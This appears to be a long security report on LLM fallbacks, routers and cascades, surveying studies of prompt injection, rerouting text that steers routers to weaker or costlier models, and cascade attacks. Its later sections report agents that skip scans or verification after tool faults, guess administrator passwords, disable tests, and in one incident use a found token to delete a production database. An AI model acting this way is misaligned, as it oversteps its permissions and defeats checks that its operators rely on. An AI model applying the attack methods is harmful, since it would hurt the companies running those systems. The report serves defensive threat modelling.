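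A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. If the application is streaming, or receiving the answer piece by piece, the backup model continues from the text already written, but it doesn't receive the first model's private reasoning or tool requests. An agent could therefore lose track of what it was about to do, and the developer has to remove some of the first model's unfinished tool requests before the next turn. If the application isn't streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the backup starts again.

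The response names the model that produced it and marks the point where one model took over from another. A developer can miss a mid-answer switch in a streamed response, because the stream begins by naming the requested model and only the later marker shows which model finished. A switch is also easy to miss when the API has stored an earlier one, because no model declined the new request and the response therefore has no marker. A monitor that counts only markers would record one switch and miss the fallback model's responses over the following hour. The model name and the list of attempts in each response still show which model answered.

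Outages don't trigger this fallback. If Fable is overloaded, has an error or has reached a rate limit, the developer gets that error back and must handle it separately. If the backup is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal and suggests a model to try directly. The fallback therefore fails closed, since the flagged request goes unanswered and does not return to Fable. Someone who can use up the backup's allowance can also cause flagged requests to be refused instead of switched to the backup, which would slow the support desk down but wouldn't expose any files.

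### Why a weaker model may be the safer choice

Sending a dangerous request to a less capable model can limit the harm, even if that model is a little more willing to help. Someone who asks for help with a cyberattack gains less from a model that is worse at cyberattacks. An outright refusal would limit the harm further, but classifiers make mistakes, and many flagged requests come from people doing legitimate work. Anthropic argues that for these people an answer from Opus is far better than no answer.

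The mistakes are common enough to matter. At launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but technical work triggers them much more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8 per cent of tasks in one general set of tests and declined about 35 per cent of the long tasks in another. If all of those tasks had ended in a refusal, Fable would have been much less useful.

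Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, compares the model running with its fallbacks against Mythos 5.1, which has none, in about 720 simulated scenarios each. The version with fallbacks behaved slightly worse on several measures because the backup models answered some requests that the newer model would have refused. Anthropic notes that the backup models are also less able to give serious help with anything harmful.

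Falling back to a less capable model is reasonable when the person making the request is the threat. Prompt injection is different, because the attacker wants to use the agent's permissions and doesn't need an especially capable model. Opus 4.8 may know less than Fable about writing malware, but it can call the same upload tool.

### Could planted text cause a switch?

Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, which Anthropic says includes memory, content from connected services, search results and files. Anthropic adds that content the user didn't type can trigger a block. This seems to imply that a stranger could plant text in a document to make an agent switch models, although Anthropic doesn't describe such an attack. To benefit, the attacker would need a workflow with switching enabled, one passage that triggers a classifier that has a backup model, and another passage that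 misleads the backup model.

Anthropic's injection tests for Fable 5.1 come close to testing the first part. Anthropic used Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that learns to write injections by practising on test scenarios. In 40 coding scenarios with fallback switched on, Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. When Anthropic used a stronger version of Shade on the same scenarios, the share fell to about 64 per cent.

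The tasks were the same in both tests, so they can't easily explain the difference. The attackers' text probably affected how often the classifier triggered. But something else could have changed between the two runs, and the results don't separate switches caused by the injection from those caused by the task. A direct test would run each task with and without the planted text and compare how often the model switched. This would take little effort, so it would be sensible for anyone running such a workflow.

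### Is the backup easier to mislead?

Even if planted text can force a switch, this helps the attacker only when the backup model is easier to mislead. The cleanest comparison is in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 separately, with no fallback. The table gives both models' attack success rates with extended reasoning turned on. The safeguards are additional layers of protection against injection.

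| Type of agent | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Mythos 5, with safeguards | Opus 4.8, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.45% | 7.03% | 0.41% | 2.09% |
| Computer use | 0.82% | 7.14% | 0.46% | 5.11% |
| Browser | 29.7% | 31.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |

For coding and computer use, Opus 4.8 was clearly weaker than Mythos 5. In the browser, the two models were about equal without safeguards, but Opus 4.8 was more resistant with the safeguards deployed at the time, so a forced switch to it would have made a browser agent safer. Anthropic later built better browser safeguards, which nearly eliminated the difference by cutting the rates to 0 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.08 per cent for Opus 4.8.

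The September tests of Fable 5.1 included its fallback, Opus 4.8, so they measured the whole system. In the first coding test, 9.26 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rate was 9.77 per cent for requests that Opus 4.8 answered and zero for the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered, though zero in 369 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 per cent. The stronger attacker succeeded 56.87 per cent of the time, again only through Opus 4.8, while Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 requests that it handled. These figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the stronger attacker's requests to Opus 4.8 succeeded.

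Those comparisons probably exaggerate the difference between the models. Fable 5.1 handled only the requests that its classifier let through, which may have been easier to resist. Gray Swan had also trained the first attacker on earlier Claude models, so its attacks may work better on Opus 4.8 than on a newer model. Both attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario and had practised on the same scenarios, which few real attackers could do. Still, the June results for coding agents show a difference in the same direction, and the classifier's filtering doesn't affect them.

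The browser test resembles the invented calculation. Anthropic made 1,100 attempts without safeguards, and 29 succeeded. About 16 per cent of the attempts involved a switch to the backup model, and 21 of these succeeded. The success rate was therefore roughly 12 per cent with a switch and 0.9 per cent without one. Anthropic had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, the backup's immediate predecessor, which may have made them more effective against Opus 4.8. No attempts succeeded with the strongest safeguards on.

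A fourth test, which used a fixed set of attacks collected from public competitions, found almost no difference. The attacks succeeded in 0.06 per cent of runs when a backup answered and 0.07 per cent when Fable 5.1 did. However, fixed attacks are a weak test of a new model, and five successes in more than 7,000 runs are too few for a useful comparison.

A switch to Opus 4.8 can fairly be called a weakening for coding agents, but for browser agents it depended on which safeguards were running. Safeguards also helped in coding, where a check that inspects tool results before the model acts on them cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent. A company that relies on this fallback should make sure that any such check still runs after the switch.

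### The June 2026 dispute

For requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic originally planned a different safeguard from visible switching. The original system card, released with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, stated that these safeguards would not be visible to the user and that Fable "will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic would instead make Fable less effective by methods such as altering the prompt or using steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal activity while it runs.

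Anthropic reversed this policy within two days, after many complaints. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly and produce few false alarms, so Anthropic chose that approach to release the model quickly. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From then on, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

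Accounts differ on what the first version did. Fortune (2026) described Fable as defaulting to a less capable model, which would be a hidden switch. Anthropic ruled that out in the original card, and in the revised card of 11 June it also described the first version as changing the model's capabilities while it ran. Anthropic's statements therefore describe hidden degradation rather than hidden switching. The policy itself was disclosed in the system card, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the card was 319 pages long and that users would get no notice when the safeguard affected their own requests.

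A support desk would rarely have triggered this safeguard. The dispute matters for threat modelling because a workflow's owner can test a backup model named in the response, but has no obvious way to test an unannounced change to the main model. A bad answer might come from an attack, an ordinary mistake or the provider's safeguard, and the logs would look the same in each case.

Anthropic's worry about probing is also legitimate. If the switch to another model were visible, an attacker could use their own account to learn which planted text triggers it, then perfect that text before sending it to somebody else's agent. Hiding the switch would make this harder, but the owner could not tell which model had acted with the company's permissions. For an agent with access to private files, the owner's need to know this seems more important than making probing harder.

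### What else changes at a switch

In a fallback between two Claude models, the API sends the backup the same request, including the developer's instructions and the list of tools. With a few exceptions, it rejects the request at the start if a named backup doesn't support a feature the request uses. A switch to another provider has no such check, and the gateway has to translate the request.

Translating a request for the backup model may change how that model treats the developer's standing instructions. Providers put these instructions in different places and train their models to give them different weight. If a gateway merges them with the user's message, the backup may no longer give them priority over what the user asks. The support desk's instruction never to attach internal price lists could then carry no more weight than a customer's request for one.

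Providers also use different formats for tool calls. A gateway that converts between them might drop a setting that the second provider doesn't support, such as a limit on which tools the model may call. The host should therefore check every tool call itself, whichever model made it.

Some filters belong to one provider and don't apply to requests sent to another. Even the same model can have different protections on different platforms. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, says the software's setting for Claude fallbacks works only through Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, the software ignores the setting and shows a warning. A team that tested its fallback on one platform and then moved to another could lose that fallback.

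The second provider could also store prompts in another country or keep them for longer. Retention can differ even within one company. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, but describes Opus 5 as compatible with an arrangement under which it keeps no data. A company that chose Opus 5 for that reason and added Fable as a backup would break its own rule against retention the first time it switched to Fable. The support desk's prompts sometimes contain internal documents, so the company needs to approve both providers for that material.

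Finally, a switch to another model can go unnoticed. Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a successful response, so a monitor that watches for errors won't detect it. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to investigate when the two numbers diverge. It also warns that the fallback setting doesn't apply to model calls made inside a tool, so one agent in a workflow may switch models while another stops.

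Professional testers had the same difficulty. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded Fable 5's switches in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 declined, and 55.56 per cent when those counted as failures. A good security test result for "Fable" may also describe two models, and an attacker may be able to choose which one to face.

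## Attacks on systems that choose which model answers

Routers and cascades choose between models on every request, usually to save money. An attacker who wants a particular model to answer only has to influence that choice. With a fallback, which switches models only after something has gone wrong, the attacker would have to wait for an outage or provoke a refusal.

### One request through three designs

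Suppose a support desk has a cheap model and a strong one, and a customer asks in a ticket how to move a software licence to a new laptop.

In a router, a small classifier reads the ticket before either model does and estimates how much it needs the strong model. If this score is below a threshold, the cheap model answers, and otherwise the strong one does. Only one model runs, and the router doesn't check the answer.

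In a cascade, the cheap model always answers first. A decision module, often another small language model, then evaluates the ticket and the answer together. If the module rates the answer good enough, the customer gets it. Otherwise, the strong model answers the ticket, and the customer gets that answer instead.

With a failure-triggered fallback, the ticket goes to the main model first, however easy it is, and is sent to the second model only if the main one fails or declines.

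To change the outcome of a router, an attacker has to shift a score. In a cascade, the attacker has to change the cheap model's answer and the decision module's output, and in a fallback, the attacker has to cause a failure. Products can combine these designs, for example by giving each model behind a router its own fallback, so a threat model may need to cover all three.

### Control plane integrity

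*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) borrows the networking term "control plane" for software that organises the use of one or more language models. Control plane integrity means that hostile requests cannot subvert the software's decisions about which models to call and what to send them.

To test for this, the owner needs a policy that says how the system should use its models. For a router, the policy might be that the strong model handles at most a share ε of requests:

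requests sent to the strong model ÷ all requests ≤ ε

An attack succeeds if the attacker's requests break the routing policy, even if the answers are good. For example, a customer who manipulates a router into using the strong model every time gets better service at the company's expense. Security tests of the strong and weak models would find nothing wrong, because both are working as intended.

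A cost policy covers only cost, so the support desk would probably also want a rule that tickets needing internal documents never go to a model it hasn't tested with those documents.

### How unrelated text changes the route

A router learns from past examples which features of a request tend to go with needing a strong model, because it can't measure difficulty directly. Text unrelated to the question can supply those features.

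Shafran and colleagues automated the search for such text. Their program takes a short string of tokens, picks one position at random, tries 32 replacements there and keeps whichever gives the highest score. It repeats this up to 100 times. They ran the search on the string alone, so they could put the finished string in front of any question.

The method was tested on four routers from the open-source project RouteLLM, each set to send roughly half of ordinary requests to the strong model. When the attacker had full access to the router, the added text redirected between 73 and 100 per cent of the requests that would have gone to the cheap model, depending on the router and the set of questions. It moved no requests from the strong model to the cheap one. A search took between 6 and 31 minutes on average, on a machine with one graphics card. Scores on school mathematics problems rose from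 44–50 per cent to 63–67 per cent, because the strong model answered nearly all of them.

Telling the router to treat a question as complex didn't work well. This makes sense for a classifier, which responds to patterns and has not learnt to follow instructions. A router made by prompting a general-purpose language model may be more likely to obey. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns against giving such a router both untrusted text and the authority to relax its own rules.

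Adding ordinary words to a request can also change which model a router chooses, without any search or access to the router. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, took requests that a router had sent to the weaker model, on subjects such as writing and role play, and added words related to mathematics or coding. On average, 98 per cent of these requests then went to the stronger model.

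### Three things an attacker might want

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, distinguish three goals:

- **Raising cost.** Easy requests go to the expensive model.
- **Lowering quality.** Difficult requests go to the weak model, which answers them badly.
- **Reaching a less protected model.** A harmful request goes to a model that is less likely to refuse it.

For the first two goals, the paper assumes an attacker between the user and the system who adds text to other people's requests. A compromised gateway could do this, but it could also change the answers directly, so it would have little need to fool a router. For the support desk, the stranger who writes the ticket is a more plausible attacker. For the third goal, the attacker is the user.

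Zhang and colleagues tested the same four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. One router is a classifier built on BERT, a small language model. Another uses matrix factorisation to score how well each model suits a request. The third looks up similar past requests, and the fourth is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B.

Each attack assumes one of three levels of access to the router. A white-box attacker uses the router's internal weights to guide the search. A grey-box attacker sees only the router's scores. In the setting the paper calls box-free, the attacker knows nothing about the router and has a language model write readable text that captures what difficult questions have in common. This setting is not entirely box-free, since the researchers used the four routers under test to choose the difficult questions.

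The paper's conclusion gives an average attack success rate above 80 per cent. That figure is about right for attacks meant to raise cost, but much too high for attacks with the other goals. The table summarises nine combinations of router and attack for each goal, and the means are simple averages of the paper's results.

| Goal | Requests tested | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
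| Raising cost | School mathematics | 41% | 80% | 99% |
| Lowering quality | School mathematics | 9% | 47% | 95% |
| Reaching a less protected model | Harmful requests | 6% | 33% | 92% |

An attack succeeds if it changes which model receives the request, regardless of what that model answers. Pushing requests to the strong model is probably easier than pushing them to the weak one because extra text, especially strange text, makes a request look more complicated. On the Llama-based router, some text designed to lower a request's score raised it instead.

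The effect of attacks on harmful requests also varies greatly by router. On the matrix factorisation router, the best attack raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 42.8 to 73.4 per cent. On the Llama-based router, the same method lowered it slightly, from 40.4 to 39.5 per cent. Even without an attack, the system was much less safe than its strong model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4 per cent of these requests and Mixtral to 76 per cent, so sending half to each gives about 43 per cent.

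### A detector for rerouting text

Zhang and colleagues built a detector, also called RerouteGuard, that compares each new request with four ordinary ones. It uses a small model trained to tell whether two requests belong to the same class, and blocks the new request if most of the comparisons mark it as hostile. The check takes about 9 milliseconds.

The detector was 99 to 100 per cent accurate on four sets of questions. The paper gives its average false positive rate as below 2.5 per cent in one place and below 4 per cent in another. On about 11,400 genuinely difficult questions, which seem the most likely to be mistaken for attacks, accuracy was 96 per cent, so the detector would have blocked about 4 per cent of them.

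When attacks are rare, a detector that wrongly flags 4 per cent of ordinary requests can block far more of them than hostile ones. If 10 requests in 10,000 are hostile, a detector that catches all 10 would also block about 400 ordinary ones. The support desk could avoid turning those customers away by sending every flagged ticket to one fixed model instead of refusing it.

The researchers tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it. Grey-box attackers who could also see the detector's output never succeeded. White-box attackers, who could use the internal workings of both the detector and the router, succeeded in 26 to 32 per cent of attempts, down from 86 to 99 per cent without the detector. The researchers didn't test an adaptive version of the readable-text attack, because that method uses no feedback. But a person who rewords a request until it gets through does use feedback,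 and is perhaps the most likely attacker. The blocking tests also covered only text that pushes easy questions to the strong model, so they provide little evidence about harmful requests steered to the weak one.

Some simpler defences did badly. A filter for unnatural text missed every readable attack, and a majority vote among all four routers hardly helped, since text that worked on one router usually worked on the others.

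### Harmful requests that reach the weaker model unaided

Kassem and colleagues reported at the EACL computational linguistics conference in March 2026 that some routers send jailbreak attempts to the weaker model even when nobody has attacked the router. Jailbreak attempts are requests designed to get a harmful answer. The table gives results from their earlier preprint for 50 plainly worded harmful requests. Two of the routers are commercial products on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models.

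| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (RouteLLM) | 4% |
| BERT classifier (RouteLLM) | 8% |
| Llama-based classifier (RouteLLM) | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 69% |

These routers seem to choose a model largely by the type of request. The RouteLLM routers sent almost all coding and mathematics questions to the strong model, including trivial ones that the weak model could answer just as well. A harmful request is often a short sentence in plain English, so a router trained to predict answer quality may classify it as easy.

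The consequences depend on the models behind the router. In the RouteLLM tests, the weak model, Mistral 7B, complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. With the matrix factorisation router choosing between them, about 96 per cent of those plainly worded requests would therefore have succeeded. The Bedrock figures are harder to interpret because the study didn't measure how often the smaller Anthropic and Meta models comply. Sending 90 per cent of harmful requests to Claude 3 Haiku is a problem only if Haiku refuses less reliably than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model in that pair.

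An attacker who wants a forbidden answer may therefore do best not to attack the router. Extra text could even send the request to the model that refuses.

### Could someone plant the preference?

A router backdoor is an association that an attacker plants in the training data so that the trained router sends certain requests where the attacker wants. Kassem and colleagues suspect something similar in the router they studied. They found that 45 of the 48 harmful requests it sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in its training data.

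This suggests that the router learnt the behaviour from its data, but it is weak evidence that an attacker put it there. Much of the data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Someone who asks a harmful question will probably vote for a model that answers it over one that refuses. If the weaker model refuses less often, honest votes could produce the same behaviour in a router.

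Strangers can contribute votes, which gives attackers one route for a deliberate attack. A company that retrains its router on its own traffic creates another. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* suggests, without testing it, that an attacker who submits many requests and can influence where they go may be able to bias later versions of the router.

### What forced escalation costs

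Suppose a request costs 1 unit on the cheap model and 20 on the strong one, and a cascade escalates 20 per cent of requests. Every request pays for the cheap model and one in five also pays for the strong one, so the mean cost is

1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5

That is a quarter of the cost of using the strong model for everything. If an attacker makes every request escalate, the mean becomes 1 + 20 = 21, which is more than four times the usual cost and slightly worse than having no cascade. A router with the same prices would go from 4.8 to 20, because it pays for only one model each time. (Both sums ignore the small cost of the router or decision module.)

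An attacker rarely controls all the traffic. If a share *a* of requests is hostile and always escalates, while the rest behave normally, the mean is 5 + 16*a*. The mean rises to 6.6 if a tenth of requests are hostile, and doubles to 10 if about 31 per cent are.

Someone who only wants to run up a bill can more easily send more requests, longer requests, or genuinely difficult questions. Rerouting text is more useful to a customer who pays a low flat price that assumes most requests go to the cheap model. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage, because the customer gets strong-model answers for less than they would cost directly. At the support desk, a stranger might also use rerouting text to trigger the cost-limit fallback.

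### Attacking both parts of a cascade

Misleading the cheap model may not be enough to defeat a cascade, because the decision module can notice the bad answer and escalate. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, therefore attack both parts together. They add a few tokens to the end of a question and build them in alternating steps:

1. Search for tokens that make the cheap model answer wrongly.
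2. Search for more tokens that steer the decision module, preferring ones that leave the wrong answer in place.
3. Repeat both steps. The standard attack uses two rounds and eight tokens in all.

The attacker can set how many of the wrong answers the decision module escalates to the strong model. Accuracy falls if the module accepts them all, and cost rises if the attacker's text makes it escalate every request.

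The study covered 33 configurations, 23 with two models and 10 with three. In white-box tests, the attacks reduced accuracy by up to 84.6 per cent and raised token cost by up to 148.9 per cent, both in relative terms. Token cost weights the text each model processes by the model's size. The medians below come from the ten full white-box tests on two-model cascades.

| Setting | Change in accuracy, accuracy attack | Change in token cost, cost attack |
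|---|---|---|
| White-box, largest effect | −84.6% | +148.9% |
| White-box, median | −71% | +53% |
| Black-box, two-model open-source cascades with at least two parts changed | −36% to −55% | Not tested |
| Black-box, cascades of commercial models | −17% to −25% | Not tested |

The largest drop in accuracy and the largest rise in cost came from different cascades and opposite settings of the attack. Accuracy fell from 81 to 12.5 per cent on a three-model cascade, but token cost also fell by about a third because the cascade stopped early. The largest rise in cost came from a two-model cascade answering reading-comprehension questions. On that test, an unoptimised random string raised cost by 110 per cent, so most of the increase required no optimisation.

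The typical rise in cost is well below the fourfold rise in the worked example. These cascades already escalated 37 to 67 per cent of ordinary requests, which left an attacker less room to raise the cost.

In the black-box tests, Sun and colleagues optimised the text on one cascade and applied it unchanged to others. One three-model cascade lost 83 per cent of its accuracy, but it had the same first and last models as the cascade used for optimisation. The effect was much smaller with commercial models. They write in their discussion that the attack raised costs there too, but their tables show costs falling by 10 to 45 per cent. A fall would be expected, since the transferred text came from the accuracy attack.

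Sun and colleagues also argue that cascades are inherently weaker than their strongest model. For a cascade of two models, the argument comes down to this:

extra error = share of requests that stop early × (cheap model's error rate − strong model's error rate)

where both error rates refer to the requests that stop early. Suppose 80 per cent stop early, and the cheap model gets 5 per cent of those wrong where the strong model would have got 3 per cent wrong. The cascade then makes 1.6 percentage points more errors than the strong model alone. If hostile text raises the cheap model's error rate to 40 per cent and changes nothing else, the difference grows to nearly 30 points. The argument assumes that the strong model really is better on those requests. That is usually reasonable, but in one of the study's own configurations, the cascade was right 78 per cent of the time and its strong model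 76 per cent.

The attacks reduced safety in the same way. In a white-box test, a two-model cascade went from withstanding 97 per cent of harmful requests to withstanding 18 per cent, although its strong model alone withstood 98.5 per cent. Input filters gave only partial protection. The most effective filter, at its strictest setting, stopped about 80 per cent of attacks on news headlines but also interfered with 46 per cent of harmless inputs.

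### Could a real attacker do this?

The most successful attacks depend on access that outsiders seldom have. White-box attacks need the weights of the router or cascade, and grey-box attacks need the router's exact score for each request. A customer of a commercial service might guess which model answered from its speed or style, but that reveals much less than a score. The standard cascade attack also allows for more than 600,000 candidate strings per question, and a provider would surely notice that many if they were sent as requests.

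An attacker doesn't have to run the search on the target system, however. RouteLLM's routers are public, so an attacker can study their own copy and then use the resulting text against any company that runs the same routers unchanged. The text may also work on a router the attacker has never seen. Zhang and colleagues tested each group of rerouting texts on every combination of the four routers and three sets of questions. Most groups succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time in over half of the combinations. These results probably overstate how well such text would work on a commercial product, because all four routers were trained on the same collection of examples.

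The objection therefore applies to the largest numbers but not to the whole idea. An attacker can add topic words or random text without access or a query budget, and harmful requests may reach the weaker model even without these additions.

There is little evidence about commercial systems. Shafran and colleagues report that both commercial and open-source routers can be misled. Kassem and colleagues examined where the two Bedrock routers sent various requests, but didn't attack them. Zhang and colleagues experimented only on RouteLLM, though they cite a 2025 report by the security firm Adversa AI that putting a short everyday phrase before a harmful request made GPT-5's router pick a less protected model. Sun and colleagues attacked only cascades they had assembled themselves, using commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, with open-source decision modules.

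These studies also measured answers to questions and didn't test whether rerouting makes an agent's tools easier to misuse, which is the support desk's main worry. If the planner sat behind a router, a stranger's ticket could influence which model reads internal documents and requests uploads, and the cheaper model might be easier to mislead.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends choosing the model based on information the application controls, such as the declared task type or the customer's account tier. The support desk could always assign a cheap model to the reader and a strong one to the planner, so that no wording in a ticket could change which model the planner uses. This would save less money, because easy tickets would still use the strong model for planning.

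## When an agent works around a failed safeguard

A reviewer can read the rules for a fallback model, a router or a cascade in advance. But an agent whose tool has failed often improvises a workaround that nobody sees before the agent uses it. Suppose the support desk's planner has a patch ready for a customer and the scanner returns an error. The planner still has a ticket to answer and a working upload tool, so it might upload the patch unscanned.

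### How recovery drops a protection

The planner can call the scanner again, look for another tool that does the same job, or build a new sequence of steps that gets the customer the file.

Retrying is the simplest choice, but a call that returned an error may still have taken effect. If an agent sends a payment, gets a timeout and tries again, the customer may pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the first call worked before making a second. Scanning a file again is harmless, and so is using a different scanner if it checks for the same things.

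The new sequence is riskier. If the planner uploads the patch without a scan, the customer is happy and the ticket closes, but nothing has checked the file. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a workflow security downgrade, in which the agent continues towards its goal, and usually reaches it, but drops a protection that the original sequence required.

A list of the tools an agent used won't always show a downgrade. If a backup service fails and the agent makes an ordinary copy of a file before editing it, the original is still safe. If the agent edits the file before copying it, it uses the same tools but backs up the wrong version.

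The planner can skip the scan only if the upload tool accepts files that the scanner hasn't cleared. Tools like that are common in tests of customer-service agents. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes booking tools that will cancel a non-refundable reservation if the call is correctly formatted, because the rule against it exists only in a document that the model is supposed to follow. The tool raises no error, and the agent may report success. The workflow has in effect failed open, although nobody configured it to.

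### Why a fault is enough

The attacker in the study by Ma and colleagues can make a protective service fail temporarily but can't alter the agent's instructions, its tools or the evidence it receives. In one example, a scanning service shares a request allowance with another application. An attacker who controls that application uses up the allowance, so the service rejects the agent's scans. The upload service has its own allowance and keeps working. In another example, a low-privileged agent slows down a shared machine with heavy disk or network traffic, using only permitted operations.

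A filter for injected instructions would not catch this, because no text contains an instruction to skip the scan. An ordinary outage could have the same result without an attacker.

Causing a fault doesn't let the attacker choose what the agent does next or which file it is handling, so the method suits someone who already has something they want to get past the check. At the support desk, a stranger could request enough files to use up the scanner's quota, then ask for a sample configuration that the scanner would normally hold back as confidential. Ma and colleagues injected their faults directly instead of exhausting a real quota, so they tested what agents do after a fault but not how easily an outsider could cause one.

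### The fault-injection study

Ma and colleagues ran seven models on 12 task templates, four each for file operations, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protection, such as copying a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or validating access before a query. The agents read written procedures called Skills and called working tools through MCP. The researchers judged each run by the files, uploads and queries it produced, and ignored what the agent said it had done.

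Each model did each task three times with no fault, three times with random faults and three times with faults aimed at the protective service, for a total of 756 runs. The percentages below cover the 747 runs that ended normally.

| | No fault | Random fault | Targeted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Protection missing for any reason | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
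| Downgrade after a fault | Not applicable | 3.6% | 16.5% |

The last row represents 9 downgrades after random faults and 41 after targeted ones. The agent still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a test of only the finished work would have passed most of them. The gap between 3.6 and 16.5 per cent is partly due to agents encountering faults at different rates in the two conditions.

The first column shows that a third of the runs lacked the required protection even when every service was working, so targeted faults explain only part of the 49.4 per cent. Subtracting the baseline leaves 15.9 percentage points, close to the 16.5 per cent that the researchers found by tracing individual runs. That agreement makes an effect of about 16 points more believable. It also implies that about two thirds of the missing protections in the targeted runs would have been missing anyway. A company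 with agents like these should probably deal first with the checks they skip when every service is working.

The effect varied widely between models. Targeted faults raised the rate of missing protection by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with runs without faults. The other four models showed no clear increase, but for different reasons. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs. GPT-4.1 mini also had no downgrades, but it ignored the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs and never finished a task with the protection in place. Counting only downgrades in a threat model would therefore hide the difference between these two models.

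The downgrade rate also varied with the type of task. Targeted faults led to downgrades in 22.2 per cent of database runs, 17.9 per cent of upload runs and 9.5 per cent of file runs.

### Do stronger models do this?

Most of the seven models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The closest tests on stronger models measure related behaviour, and their results are mixed.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether 17 models refrain from acting when they should. In one task, the user asks for a flight to be cancelled only if traveller verification succeeds, but the verification tool returns a server error. The paper describes how seven models behaved, and five of them cancelled the flight. GPT-5.5 called the tool five times, got an error each time and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It looked up the traveller's account, treated that as verification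 and cancelled. By the distinction above, GPT-5.5 downgraded after a fault, whereas Opus 4.7 bypassed the required check without encountering a fault.

The researchers chose that case to illustrate a failure, and it isn't typical of these models. In tasks with a broken critical tool that a model could do when the tool worked, Opus 4.7 held back 96 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 93 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 60 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 31 per cent. There were fewer than 40 such tasks, so small differences mean little, but the range is wide.

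ToolPrivBench, the benchmark in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), tests which tool an agent chooses after one fails. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can do the job, but each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error the first time it is called. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The standard personnel tool is briefly unavailable but would work if called again. One alternative writes straight to the database, bypassing validation.

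GPT-5.2 turned to a powerful tool 5 times before trying any ordinary one, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two. That is still under 10 per cent of scenarios. In the scenarios closest to a security downgrade, where the powerful tool bypasses a validation or approval step, the rate was 0.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 45.7 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B.

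In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested even newer models on coding tasks that the agent couldn't finish without outside help. For instance, the source folder might be read-only and belong to the administrator. GPT-5.6 Sol made at least one unsafe request in 4.1 per cent of these runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4.2 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 18.0 per cent. Unsafe requests, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test, counted even if the system refused them. All of them came after the agent had seen enough to know that it was stuck. In the read-only case, the agent tried to bypass a working safeguard, which is arguably worse than carrying on without one that had failed.

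There is less evidence from real use. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that a group of cases including disabled checks made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Most monitored completions presumably involved no failed safeguard, so the figure doesn't show how often the model behaves this way when one fails.

An agent can also do serious damage while working around an ordinary obstacle. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database. *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database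 in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware), which relies on the founder's account, adds that the cloud provider's system then wiped the backups.

### Giving the agent better information

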